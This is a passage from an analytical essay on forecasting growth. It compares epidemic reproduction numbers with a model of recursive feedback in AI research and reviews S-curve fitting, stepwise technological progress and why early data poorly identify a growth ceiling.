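The epidemic doesn't end there. At the turning point 15% of the population is infectious, and each of these people still infects almost one other. To find where it ends, divide the rate at which people catch the disease, csi, by the rate at which they recover, gi. The result is R₀s, so s shrinks by R₀s for each unit of recoveries, and s = e^(−R₀z) once a share z has recovered. When nobody is infectious any more, everyone has either recovered or escaped, so s = 1 − z and

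1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

For R₀ = 2 the solution is z ≈ 0.80. This is called the final-size equation.

| R₀ | Share infected when the epidemic starts to shrink | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

Near the threshold, raising R₀ only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2, increases the final size by more than three quarters. The timing of the peak also depends on which curve is used. The number of people infectious at one time peaks when half the population has caught the disease, but daily new infections peak earlier, when 36% have.

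The reproduction number determines the size of an epidemic but not its speed. If c and g both double, R₀ stays at 2 and the epidemic still reaches 80% of people, in half the time. Two epidemics can also grow equally fast at first but reach different sizes, because early growth depends on c − g. If c = 0.4 and g = 0.2, or c = 0.3 and g = 0.1, then c − g is 0.2 a day, but R₀ is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. To tell them apart, epidemiologists need to know how long people stay infectious, which they can learn by following patients.

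### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev applies the same kind of threshold to AI research. Let x be AI capability, measured roughly as the logarithm of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. The reproduction number is

R_AI = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is the proportional increase in research productivity that an extra unit of capability would bring without any obstacles. Only a fraction χ of this gain passes through the development pipeline into a successor model. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", which is distinct from the AI's autonomy. Closure can be high in a lab where people quickly review and use good AI-written ideas, and it is low in a fully automated lab whose results fail evaluation. The product χa is the realized gain. Research also gets harder as the easier improvements run out, and σ is the resulting proportional loss of productivity per unit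 of capability.

Suppose a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, and capability rises by 0.1. The better AI makes research 16% more productive, but the harder problems make it 18% less productive, so research slows slightly. R_AI is 0.75. If the lab gets better at using what its AI produces and χ rises to 0.8, the same step makes research 27% more productive, which outweighs the added difficulty. R_AI is then 1.2.

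If one of two identical labs gets a small head start, its lead grows with each development cycle when R_AI is above the threshold of 1 and fades when R_AI is below it. Both labs may still be making rapid progress as the lead fades.

In Burtsev's minimal model, the speed of progress is a product of three things:

dx/dt = effort × ease of the remaining research × boost from earlier AI

Effort covers money, computing power and human researchers. Doubling effort makes useful results arrive twice as fast, but it also makes the easy ideas run out twice as fast. The ratio χa/σ therefore stays the same, just as R₀ does when the infection and recovery rates both double. So more computing power or staff can speed up progress without moving R_AI across the threshold.

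The result is less secure outside the minimal model. Extra computing power may let a lab test more of its AI's ideas, which raises χ, or it may overwhelm human reviewers, which lowers χ. Burtsev accepts that both can happen. Cunningham and colleagues also model an economic loop in which AI raises output, and the higher output pays for more computing power and data. Computing power bought this way is part of the feedback, so it makes the loop stronger, whereas an outside investor's money can leave the loop's strength unchanged.

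### Why the threshold is hard to see

The boost comes from earlier AI because an improvement takes time to produce better research. Burtsev sets this delay at half a year. In this model, only the boost comes late and the limit acts at once, so a longer delay slows amplification without pushing capability past the ceiling. In the ecological example, animal populations overshoot because the limit itself acts late.

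Amplification is very slow near the threshold. At the pace of research in Burtsev's baseline without feedback, an R_AI of 1.1 would make a head start grow by about 0.8% a year, which is too slow for any benchmark to detect. The head start would take about 87 years to double. If research ran twelve times faster, it would grow by about 6% a year, which could still go undetected in noisy data. Even with unlimited effort, it could grow by at most 10% per development cycle, because each cycle multiplies it by no more than R_AI.

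AI research can therefore cross its threshold without anything dramatic happening. Similarly, in an outbreak with R₀ = 1.1, ten cases lead to eleven, and a health officer looking at weekly counts would struggle to distinguish that from chance.

### How a finite frontier ends amplification

To include a ceiling, Burtsev supposes that the present research paradigm has a frontier X and that direct research becomes less productive as x approaches it. Productivity is proportional to (1 − x/X)^β, where β sets how sharply it falls. The hardening rate is then

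σ = β/(X − x)

With X = 1 and β = 2, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 at 90% of the way. As x approaches the frontier, σ rises towards infinity while the realized gain stays finite. R_AI must therefore fall below 1 before x reaches the frontier, however strong the feedback was earlier.

In the scenarios, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI gets better, so R_AI can rise before it falls. This resembles an Allee effect, since the feedback is weak at first and strengthens with capability until the limit starts to weaken it. In the scenario with a = 3, R_AI starts at 0.75, crosses 1 when x is about 0.1, peaks at 1.06 and falls below 1 again when x is about 0.3.

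Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across important tasks, halfway to the frontier. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tests, is 80% of the way there. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain, and the peak values of R_AI follow from the equations.

| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
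|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a and β, and how steeply χ rises, to produce a range of behaviour because no direct estimates exist, so the dates in this table are not forecasts. The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys with median dates around 2050, much later than the recent forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. The 72-year interval without feedback also depends on where Burtsev places superintelligence. Moving it from 80% to 90% of the way to the frontier would lengthen that interval to 192 years.

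The relative sizes are more informative. Feedback far below the threshold still brings ASI forward by 22 years. Feedback that barely crosses the threshold, and falls back below it well before AGI, cuts the interval from 72 years to 12. An R_AI of 1 is therefore not the sharp divide that an R₀ of 1 is for a disease. An outbreak dies out when R₀ is below 1, but AI research continues when R_AI is below 1 because people keep working on it.

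In the rapid scenario, AI goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay. When AI reaches ASI, the boost to research therefore still comes from AI capability half a year earlier, just before AGI. If anything like this happened, no one could observe how AGI affected research before deciding whether to continue, because the decisive AI models would already be in use.

Several labs can also amplify together when none could alone, just as software and chip research can. If each of three labs has an internal reproduction number of 0.5 and gains another 0.3 from each of the other two, the whole network's number is 1.1. Burtsev compares an open network with closed labs that share little. The open network reaches AGI slightly sooner despite 20% less effort, then goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed labs. These numbers are also illustrative, but they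 show why a measurement inside one company could miss feedback that runs through the whole field.

Hardware can also limit growth. Suppose ASI needs 100 times the computing power of AGI, and the world has twice what AGI needs when AI reaches that level. If available computing power grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, the remaining fiftyfold increase takes about 16 years. The weak-amplification scenario would then take about 16 years to get from AGI to ASI, instead of 12. This assumes that hardware limits only which models anyone can run and does not change R_AI.

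### From human speed to machine speed

Burtsev's frontier limits the level of capability. Ord adds a limit on how fast capability can grow, which comes from a minimum generation time, and arrives at a curve with four phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at human speed.
1. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the percentage growth rate climbs. Growth is explosive in this phase.
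2. Generation times reach their minimum. The percentage rate stops rising, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve turns out to have been logistic.

Suppose each cycle of the feedback loop improves capability by 20%. If a cycle takes a year, capability grows 20% a year. If AI shortens the cycle to a month, the same improvement compounds twelve times a year, and capability grows almost ninefold annually. If a cycle can't be shorter than a month, growth continues at that rate until the ceiling slows it.

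In phase 1, observers could mistake several years of rising growth rates for the start of a singularity. When the rates level off in phase 2, observers might conclude that the explosion had failed, although capability would be growing faster than ever and could still be far below its ceiling.

Growth in phase 2 is exponential only if each trip brings the same percentage improvement. Research keeps getting harder in Burtsev's model, as it has in most industries. If that applies to AI, growth would start slowing as soon as generation times stopped falling, and phase 2 might be too short to notice. Ord acknowledges that other patterns of improvement are possible. The more robust part of the argument is that acceleration and growth can end at different times and for different reasons.

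Ord also warns that an explosion could stop short of the limit of intelligence itself. The ceiling could be the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, or the edge of what the training data cover. Growth could stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

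### Susceptible people and undiscovered ideas

In Burtsev's model, if the realized gain stays constant, R_AI is proportional to the remaining headroom, X − x, just as an epidemic's reproduction number is proportional to the share of people still susceptible. Amplification therefore ends when a share 1 − 1/R_AI of the headroom has been used up. At R_AI = 2 that share is one half, as in an epidemic with R₀ = 2.

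An epidemiologist can turn the share into a number of people. In a city of a million with no immunity, half is 500,000, and the epidemiologist can use blood tests to find out how many have already caught the disease. Nobody can count the undiscovered ideas in AI, so half of the remaining headroom could be a modest improvement on today's models or a thousandfold one, and we could not tell which even if we measured R_AI perfectly.

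R₀ also determines an epidemic's final size, because a more infectious disease reaches more people. In Burtsev's model with a fixed frontier, however, every scenario approaches the same X, and stronger feedback only speeds up the approach. A measured R_AI could help to predict how fast a transition will be, but predicting where it ends would still require an estimate of the ceiling.

An infection also always removes one person from the susceptible group, whereas a discovery can use up some ideas and lead to others. Births partly play this second role in epidemics, since they add new susceptible people and allow a disease like measles to return. But demographers know the birth rate in advance, while a new research method may appear at any time or not at all.

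A new method can restart amplification. In the weak-amplification scenario, R_AI has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the frontier, and amplification seems to be over. If a discovery then doubled X, the same AI would have three times as much headroom, and R_AI would rise to 2.2.

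## Growth in steps: one S-curve after another

Evenly spaced steps can follow an exponential closely enough to hide the limits of the methods behind them.

Take three methods that each end up multiplying capability by ten. A method has no effect before researchers find it, so its multiplier m starts at 1 and climbs to 10 along a logistic curve:

m = 1 + 9/(1 + e^(−2(t − c)))

Here t is time in years, and the midpoint c is 2.08 for the first method, 5.08 for the second and 8.08 for the third. Capability is the product of the three methods' multipliers. Because m starts at 1 rather than near zero, its logarithm is also S-shaped. On a log scale, each method's curve is steepest when m reaches 3.16, at 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 years.

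| Year | Three methods | Only the first two | Smooth growth, tenfold every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 87.7 | 100 |
| 7 | 190 | 98.1 | 215 |
| 8 | 515 | 99.7 | 464 |
| 9 | 877 | 100 | 1,000 |

On a log plot, the three methods together make an almost straight line with a gentle wave. Their combined curve stays within 15% of the smooth exponential.

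At year 4.5, in the middle of the second step, capability is 31.6. It has grown 2.4-fold in the past year and only 1.7-fold in the year before, so growth seems to an observer to be accelerating. Even if growth stayed at 2.4-fold a year, capability would pass 1,600 by year 9. An observer who instead fits a line to the whole record finds tenfold growth every three years and predicts 1,000 for that year. Someone who understands the second method knows that it can raise capability only about another threefold, and predicts a plateau at 100.

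The data fit all three. Capability reaches 877 by year 9 if researchers find the third method and stops at 100 if they don't. At year 4.5, capability differs by less than 1% between the two cases.

### Splitting a curve into pulses

Forecasters have long tried to recover the separate S-curves from the total. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, modelled systems that go through two phases of logistic growth, which may overlap or follow each other. The model adds two logistic curves:

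N(t) = K₁/(1 + e^(−4.39(t − t₁)/d₁)) + K₂/(1 + e^(−4.39(t − t₂)/d₂))

Each curve has a ceiling K, a midpoint (t₁ or t₂) and a duration d, the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The constant 4.39 is the natural logarithm of 81, which makes d equal to that time. A computer adjusts the six numbers until the sum of the two curves is as close as possible to the data. In 1999 Perrin Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel extended the method to any number of curves and called each one a "loglet", a blend of "logistic" and "wavelet".

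Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, used two such curves to describe the population of England from 1541 to 1975. The first, whose limit they attribute to medieval technology, has a ceiling of 5 million, a midpoint in 1540 and a duration of 132 years. The second, which they link to the industrial revolution, adds 48 million people, with a midpoint in 1892 and a duration of 166 years.

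By these curves, the first pulse was more than 99% complete in 1700, and the second had added only about 300,000 people. England's population then grew roughly tenfold, but a forecaster in 1700 could reasonably have put its ceiling at about 5 million.

The method describes the past much better than it predicts the future. Every extra curve adds three adjustable numbers, and with enough of them almost any rising line will fit. Marchetti and his co-authors also split the population of the United States into four pulses tied to long economic cycles, but they admit that other fits are equally good and that the method "does not say what will come next". Even two pulses can have more than one explanation. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, reanalysed England and Japan with a single population whose ceiling rises along an S-curve, and that seems to work as well.

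### Do technologies really improve in jumps?

A popular theory in management research held that each technology follows a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis examined it in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), using performance data for 23 technologies. The version they published in 2005 covered 14 technologies in four markets and contradicted the theory. Performance typically rose in sharp, irregular jumps separated by long periods without improvement.

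They later turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which has one equation for the size of the next jump and another for the wait before it. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They estimated that incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years and magnetic storage by about 42% every 15 months.

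They then withheld the last five years of each record and compared nine ways of predicting them. Without extra information about each market, the typical Step And Wait forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.3 for a logistic curve and 1.6 for an exponential. A forecast of no change over the five years did slightly better than the logistic. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies cut the Step And Wait error to a factor of about 1.14.

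The no-change forecast's success is good evidence that flat periods are common in these records, but some of the flatness comes from how the researchers kept them. The best product on sale changes only when a company launches a better one, so steady progress in the laboratory would still appear as steps. The researchers also assumed that nothing improved between jumps, which they list as a limitation. AI records have the same problem, because the best available score stays flat between model releases even if research advances steadily.

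*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), however, reviews evidence that the record performance of an entire field, as opposed to one product generation or company, improves exponentially over the long term. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across fields, so performance doubles every 23 years in the slowest field and about every 17 months in the fastest.

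These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates a series of separate inventions, each combining existing ideas, and gets an exponential trend from them. If the jumps are small and frequent, as in magnetic storage, they look like a smooth curve over a few decades. A three-year pause that barely affects a thirty-year trend still matters a lot to a government planning for the next two years.

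The simulation paper also treats it as known that the amount of effort in a field has little influence on its rate of progress. If that were true of AI, adding a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress much less than Jones's equation implies. But the evidence comes from fields staffed by people, and none of their workforces has grown a thousandfold in a few years.

### What happens when S-curves multiply

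England's pulses add together, whereas the three methods in the table multiply. Starting from 1, three steps that each add 9 give 10, 19 and 28, so the later steps are much smaller percentage gains. Three steps that each multiply by ten give 10, 100 and 1,000.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the parts of an AI system multiply. Training a model to reason step by step requires a strong base model, and it makes that base model far more useful. They prove a theorem about the product of n S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

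f(t) = S(t − α) × S(t − 2α) × … × S(t − nα)

S(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The spacing α is at least 2, in units of time chosen so that each curve on its own starts out growing at a rate of 1. The theorem divides growth into three phases:

1. Up to t = 0, f(t) lies between one fifth of e^(nt − αn(n+1)/2) and the whole of it. This is exponential growth at a rate of n.
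2. From t = 0 to t = nα, let j be the number of curves whose inflection points are still ahead. Then f(t) lies between e^(−αj(j+1)/2)/20 and e^(−αj(j−1)/2). Roughly, f(t) follows e^(−(α/2)(n − t/α)²).
3. After t = nα, f(t) lies between 1/4 and 1, so growth is nearly over.

The proof depends on each S-curve being close to an exponential well before its inflection point and close to 1 well after it. In the first phase, the total grows like a product of n exponentials. As curves pass their inflection points and level off near 1, fewer exponentials contribute to growth.

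The growth rate makes this easier to see. A product's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and the growth rate of each logistic factor is the share of its ceiling still unused:

growth rate of f = [1 − S(t − α)] + [1 − S(t − 2α)] + … + [1 − S(t − nα)]

With three curves, the growth rate starts near 3, drops to about 2 when the first saturates, then to about 1, then to zero. It can never rise, because each curve's unused share continues to shrink. The growth rate is the slope on a log plot, so the line keeps flattening. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base, but "a long slowdown" would be a better name.

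Growth recovered in the table, where the methods also multiply, because each method had no effect on capability until someone found it. In the theorem, every component grows exponentially from the beginning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The regression that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data is closer to the table, because it multiplies the base model by 1 plus a reasoning term, and reasoning has little effect while that term is small. They drop the 1 to simplify the theorem, which is partly why the slowdown there is uninterrupted. They also say that the assumption that components multiply still needs a good deal of testing.

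Even without the simplification, growth on a log scale slows whenever a component saturates, and only another component can speed it up again. In the theorem, growth can speed up only if researchers add a component that was not in the original product or make an existing one steeper.

Steeper curves give only a temporary boost if their ceilings stay the same. A method that offers a tenfold gain still offers only that if researchers exploit it twice as fast, and they then need its replacement sooner. Lasting acceleration requires bigger steps or shorter gaps between them. Tenfold steps average 115% growth a year if they come every three years, and 364% if they come every 18 months. Recursive self-improvement could produce a burst of progress by helping researchers exploit the current method faster, but to keep growth accelerating, it would have to help them find new methods faster and faster.

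### Telling steps from a smooth curve

Flat periods are the most obvious sign of steps, but they appear only if the gains from each method level off well before gains from the next begin. In the table, growth is about 2.9-fold a year in the middle of the second step and 1.6-fold a year on either side of it, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. If the steps were twice as steep, growth would vary from eightfold a year to about 6% a year, and the pauses would be easy to see.

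When the pauses between steps are hard to see, a known invention at the point where the curve bends can help identify a new step. In Japan's case, Marchetti and colleagues fit a second pulse that adds 103 million people to an earlier limit of 33 million and follows the country's turn to Western technology in the 1860s. Historians know that date without looking at the population curve, so the match counts as independent evidence.

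Linking a bend in a capability curve to an invention is much weaker evidence if someone found the bend first and then looked for a cause. AI companies announce something new nearly every month, so any bend will have a plausible invention near it. A stricter test is to remove the invention. For instance, if a model loses most of the recent gain when its developers switch off step-by-step reasoning, then reasoning probably caused the step.

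Even a clearly identified step does not show when the next one will come. Sood and colleagues tested whether a technology's past jumps and waits helped predict its next wait, after allowing for some technologies moving faster than others. The t-values were 0.3 for the size of the last jump, −0.8 for the length of the last wait, and −0.1 for the average of earlier waits. A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and it usually has to be about 2 or more in either direction to be convincing, so none of the three clearly helped. However, waits were longer in markets with more competing technologies, and shorter for technologies that had already made many jumps.

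Such facts can improve an estimate of the average wait between steps, but the average doesn't closely predict when the next step will come. If steps arrived at random and three years apart on average, 28% of waits would last less than a year and 14% would last more than six. After three years without a step, the expected remaining wait would still be three years.

The next step may also come from a technology that forecasters have stopped watching. LCD monitors first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before LCDs passed them permanently in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes after 1996, and for a while the performance data would have supported its decision.

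## Why early data say little about the ceiling

Even if growth follows one smooth curve to its ceiling, with no further step, a forecaster has to estimate that ceiling from early data that barely depend on it.

### Two equations that differ by one sign

Compare the logistic equation with its mirror image:

dN/dt = N(1 − N/K)

dN/dt = N(1 + N/K)

In the mirror-image model, the percentage growth rate rises with N, and K is the value of N at which that rate has doubled, not a ceiling. Both models start at N = 1 and stay close to plain exponential growth, dN/dt = N, while N is much smaller than K.

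They are easy to solve with u = 1/N. For the logistic, du/dt = 1/K − u, so u decays exponentially towards 1/K. For the mirror image, the sign of 1/K flips. Let E = e^t be the level that a pure exponential would have reached by time t. Then

logistic: N = E/(1 + (E − 1)/K)

explosive: N = E/(1 − (E − 1)/K)

When K = 100 and E = 10, the denominators are 1.09 and 0.91, so the logistic curve is at 9.2 and the explosive curve is at 11.0. Raising the logistic's ceiling to 1,000 puts it at 9.9. The explosive curve with K = 100 becomes infinite at E = 101, where its denominator reaches zero.

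| Pure exponential | Logistic, K = 100 | Logistic, K = 1,000 | Explosive, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10.99 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 98.0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 10,000 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 91.8 | infinite |

If the exponential doubles every year, it reaches 10 after 3.3 years and 101 after 6.7, when the explosive curve reaches its singularity. Halfway to that point, the explosive curve is only 10% above the exponential and the logistic only 8% below it. Someone whose measurements are off by 10% can't tell which of the three curves they are on, and METR's error bars on AI time horizons are much wider than that.

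The table assumes that the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same data, which makes the problem harder. An exponential that grows 4% more slowly passes through both ends of the logistic curve, at 1 and 9.17, and is never more than 2.3% away from it in between. One that grows 4% faster stays within 2.6% of the explosive curve. The forecaster therefore has to detect a bend of two or three percent. Taking many readings helps if their errors are independent, but it does not remove an error that all the readings share, such as one caused by a test whose later questions are harder than its designers think.

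### How much of the curve is enough

With perfect readings, none of this would matter. The distance between u and 1/K shrinks by the same factor in every equal interval of time, so three evenly spaced readings are enough to find the ceiling:

1/K = (u₀u₂ − u₁²)/(u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data at hand are enough to determine them. In *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, Simpson and Maclaren (2024) stress that many models are structurally but not practically identifiable. The formula shows how this happens. On an exact exponential, u₀u₂ equals u₁². Early on a logistic curve the two are still nearly equal, and a tiny error in one reading can exceed the difference between them.

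The next table shows the size of the effect when the true ceiling is 100, the first reading is 1, and the only error is 3% in the middle reading.

| Last reading | Ceiling found if the middle reading is 3% too low | Ceiling found if it is 3% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (explosive) | 49 |
| 25 | 142 | 79 |
| 50 | 109 | 93 |
| 75 | 103 | 98 |
| 90 | 101 | 99 |

In the top row, a reading 3% too low makes the estimate of K negative, and the logistic equation then predicts growth to infinity in a finite time. If the early doublings take a year each, the forecaster would put that time at just under six years. By then the real process would be at 85 and levelling off.

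Forecasters usually have more than three readings, and more than one contains an error. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how such errors affect the fit. By their rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95% for the same case. Under these conditions, a forecaster at the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 100 can say only that the ceiling is roughly between 80 and 120. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the rule doesn't account for the risk that the real process isn't logistic.

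*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2021) derives how much each reading, N, depends on the ceiling, K. Once the process is well above its starting level, raising K by one unit raises the reading by roughly (N/K)² units. The increase is 0.01 units when the process is at 10% of its ceiling, 0.25 at half, and 0.81 at 90%.

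Corals regrowing on part of the Great Barrier Reef provide an example. A logistic fit to the reef survey has coral cover starting at 0.7% of the area, growing at a rate of 0.91 a year and levelling off at 80%. After 2.7 years, cover is about 8%. If the ceiling were 90% instead of 80%, cover at that point would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the fit's typical error is 2.3 points.

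Sharp and colleagues then generated artificial readings at 2.7 and 6.8 years and tried to recover the growth rate and the ceiling. The range of plausible ceilings was "extremely wide", even though by 6.8 years the coral is well past its inflection point, at 66% cover. This is because a slower growth rate can offset a higher ceiling. For example, a rate of 0.85 and a ceiling of 90% give the same 66% and lower the 2.7-year reading by only one point. Readings from year 11, when the curve is nearly flat, largely remove the ambiguity. But readings from the second and third dates alone were not enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting level together.

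Real outbreaks show the same delay. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted an S-curve every two days during Toronto's second wave of SARS in 2003, which reached its turning point on 24 May. The estimated maximum number of cases was 223 with data to 25 May and 271 with data to 29 May, then settled near 249 from 2 June. The range given with the first estimate, 200 to 247, narrowly excluded that final value.

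Error ranges are often too narrow because of how forecasters calculate them. The usual range, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is always finite. Simpson and Maclaren cite work in econometrics showing that when data barely constrain a parameter, a valid range generally has to be unbounded. They prefer to fix the parameter at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and note how much worse the fit becomes. If the fit stays good however high the ceiling K goes, the data give a lower limit on K but no upper limit. Early in a curve, the correct answer may be a range such as "at least 40, possibly infinite".

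Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. According to Modis, who had made some 15,000 to 20,000 such fits over 22 years, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as possible. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates still turned out 18% too low ten years later. He attributed this to bad luck, since the error was within the expected 20% margin.

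Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that in a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the forecast date until the real inflection point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current level. These are the same mistake, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. There is therefore reason to doubt a logistic fit to a rising curve if it shows the slowdown starting about now.

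### A good fit is not a good forecast

A model's in-sample fit is how closely it matches the data used to set its parameters, while held-out fit is how closely it matches data the forecaster kept back. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) treats held-out checking as a requirement for any model meant for prediction, since the outcomes to be predicted are by definition not in the data used for fitting.

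In-sample fit is especially uninformative for smooth rising curves, because nearly any model fits them. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020, leaving out different days each time (*Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, 2020). Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the calculated error ranges were no thicker than the lines on the graph. Yet the curves levelled off at very different totals. When they replaced the last reading with random values that varied by about 20%, the forecasts for Britain, then early in its epidemic, scattered so widely that they showed little beyond "exponential growth". The forecasts for Italy, which was further along, scattered less.

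The algebra behind this is short. Early on, the logistic curve with ceiling K and midpoint t₀ is approximately

N ≈ K e^(−kt₀) e^(kt)

Early data determine the growth rate k and the product K e^(−kt₀), where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the midpoint, but a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same product. If k is 0.2 a day, doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by three and a half days leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

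So far the forecaster has at least known that the curve was logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which even perfect data can't help:

dN/dt = N × min(1, 2 − 2N/K)

In this model, growth is purely exponential until N reaches half the ceiling, when the limit starts to act. Processes with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are therefore identical until N reaches 50, and even infinitely many exact readings below that point would not distinguish them. (Ord's result that no finite stretch of data can settle whether growth is singular has a similar basis.) In simulations of a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, two epidemics with quite different levels of immunity and incubation periods follow the same curve for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

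Choosing the wrong S-curve can make an estimate of the ceiling too high or too low. In the theta-logistic with θ = 5, percentage growth has fallen by 3% when the process is halfway to its ceiling. A forecaster who assumes an ordinary logistic would infer that the process was 3% of the way there, and put the ceiling at 16 times its true level. On a Gompertz curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling, percentage growth has halved by the time the process reaches 10% of the ceiling. The same forecaster would expect growth to stop at 19% of the true ceiling.

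Data may not show which S-curve is right either. Simpson, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, compared three S-curve models using data from a regrowing coral reef. The data determined the parameters of the logistic model well, but not those of the Gompertz model or the Richards model, which has an extra parameter for where the curve bends. With the Gompertz model, the time scale of regrowth was 625 days when the researchers estimated the starting level of coral from the data, but 1,429 days when they followed the more standard practice of ignoring the variability in that level.

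The logistic is not a safe choice, because its parameters are easier to identify partly as a result of the equation fixing the inflection point at half the ceiling. If that assumption is wrong, the data will identify the wrong ceiling quite precisely. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty". The assumption may be reasonable for corals. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) uses a different test, which so far favours the logistic or Richards model over the Gompertz model that many reef researchers use. But ecologists can run such tests on reefs that have grown back. In 1998, the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam used simulated data from known models to show that goodness of fit was an inadequate guide to which model had produced the data.

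### Turning points near a threshold

Some turning points are hard to forecast even with the right model and excellent data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Predictability* with a model of COVID-19 under lockdown. It adds one group to the standard epidemic model, people who can't catch the disease because they are confined. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. In the long run a share p/(p + q) remains exposed, and the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀p/(p + q). Infections peak and decline if this number is below 1, but return to exponential growth at a slower rate if it is above 1.

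Growth slows right after a lockdown whether or not the measures are strong enough to produce a peak, so the slowdown doesn't show that a peak is coming.

When there is a peak, its date is

t = ln[βq/(g(p + q) − βp)]/(p + q)

where t is the time since the lockdown began, β is the infection rate and g is the rate at which people recover or die. As the reproduction number approaches 1, the bracket g(p + q) − βp approaches zero and the date runs off to infinity. Take β = 0.425, g = 0.021 and q = 0.062 a day, which are typical of the fits to Spanish data. If 0.25% of confined people return to normal contact each day, infections peak after 70 days. If 0.30% do, they peak after 87 days. At 0.33% there is no peak until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. No health ministry could measure p that finely.

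Using Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues found a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Their 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it allowed for a peak and because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which no fit to earlier data could have taken into account. Even after the peak, with three more weeks of data, the date on which active cases would drop below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

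To check whether poor data were to blame, they repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors. The forecasts still diverged. They had chosen parameters under which the epidemic would escape control, yet the fit gave a 3% chance that it wouldn't. Adding more days of data did not reliably narrow the range of forecasts.

They conclude that no one can precisely forecast a turning point. The regional results are a little more encouraging. Forecasts were most scattered in the regions closest to the threshold, so a reproduction number of 3 would be easier to forecast from than one of 1.05. That helps little with AI research, where some estimates of the feedback fall on both sides of the threshold.

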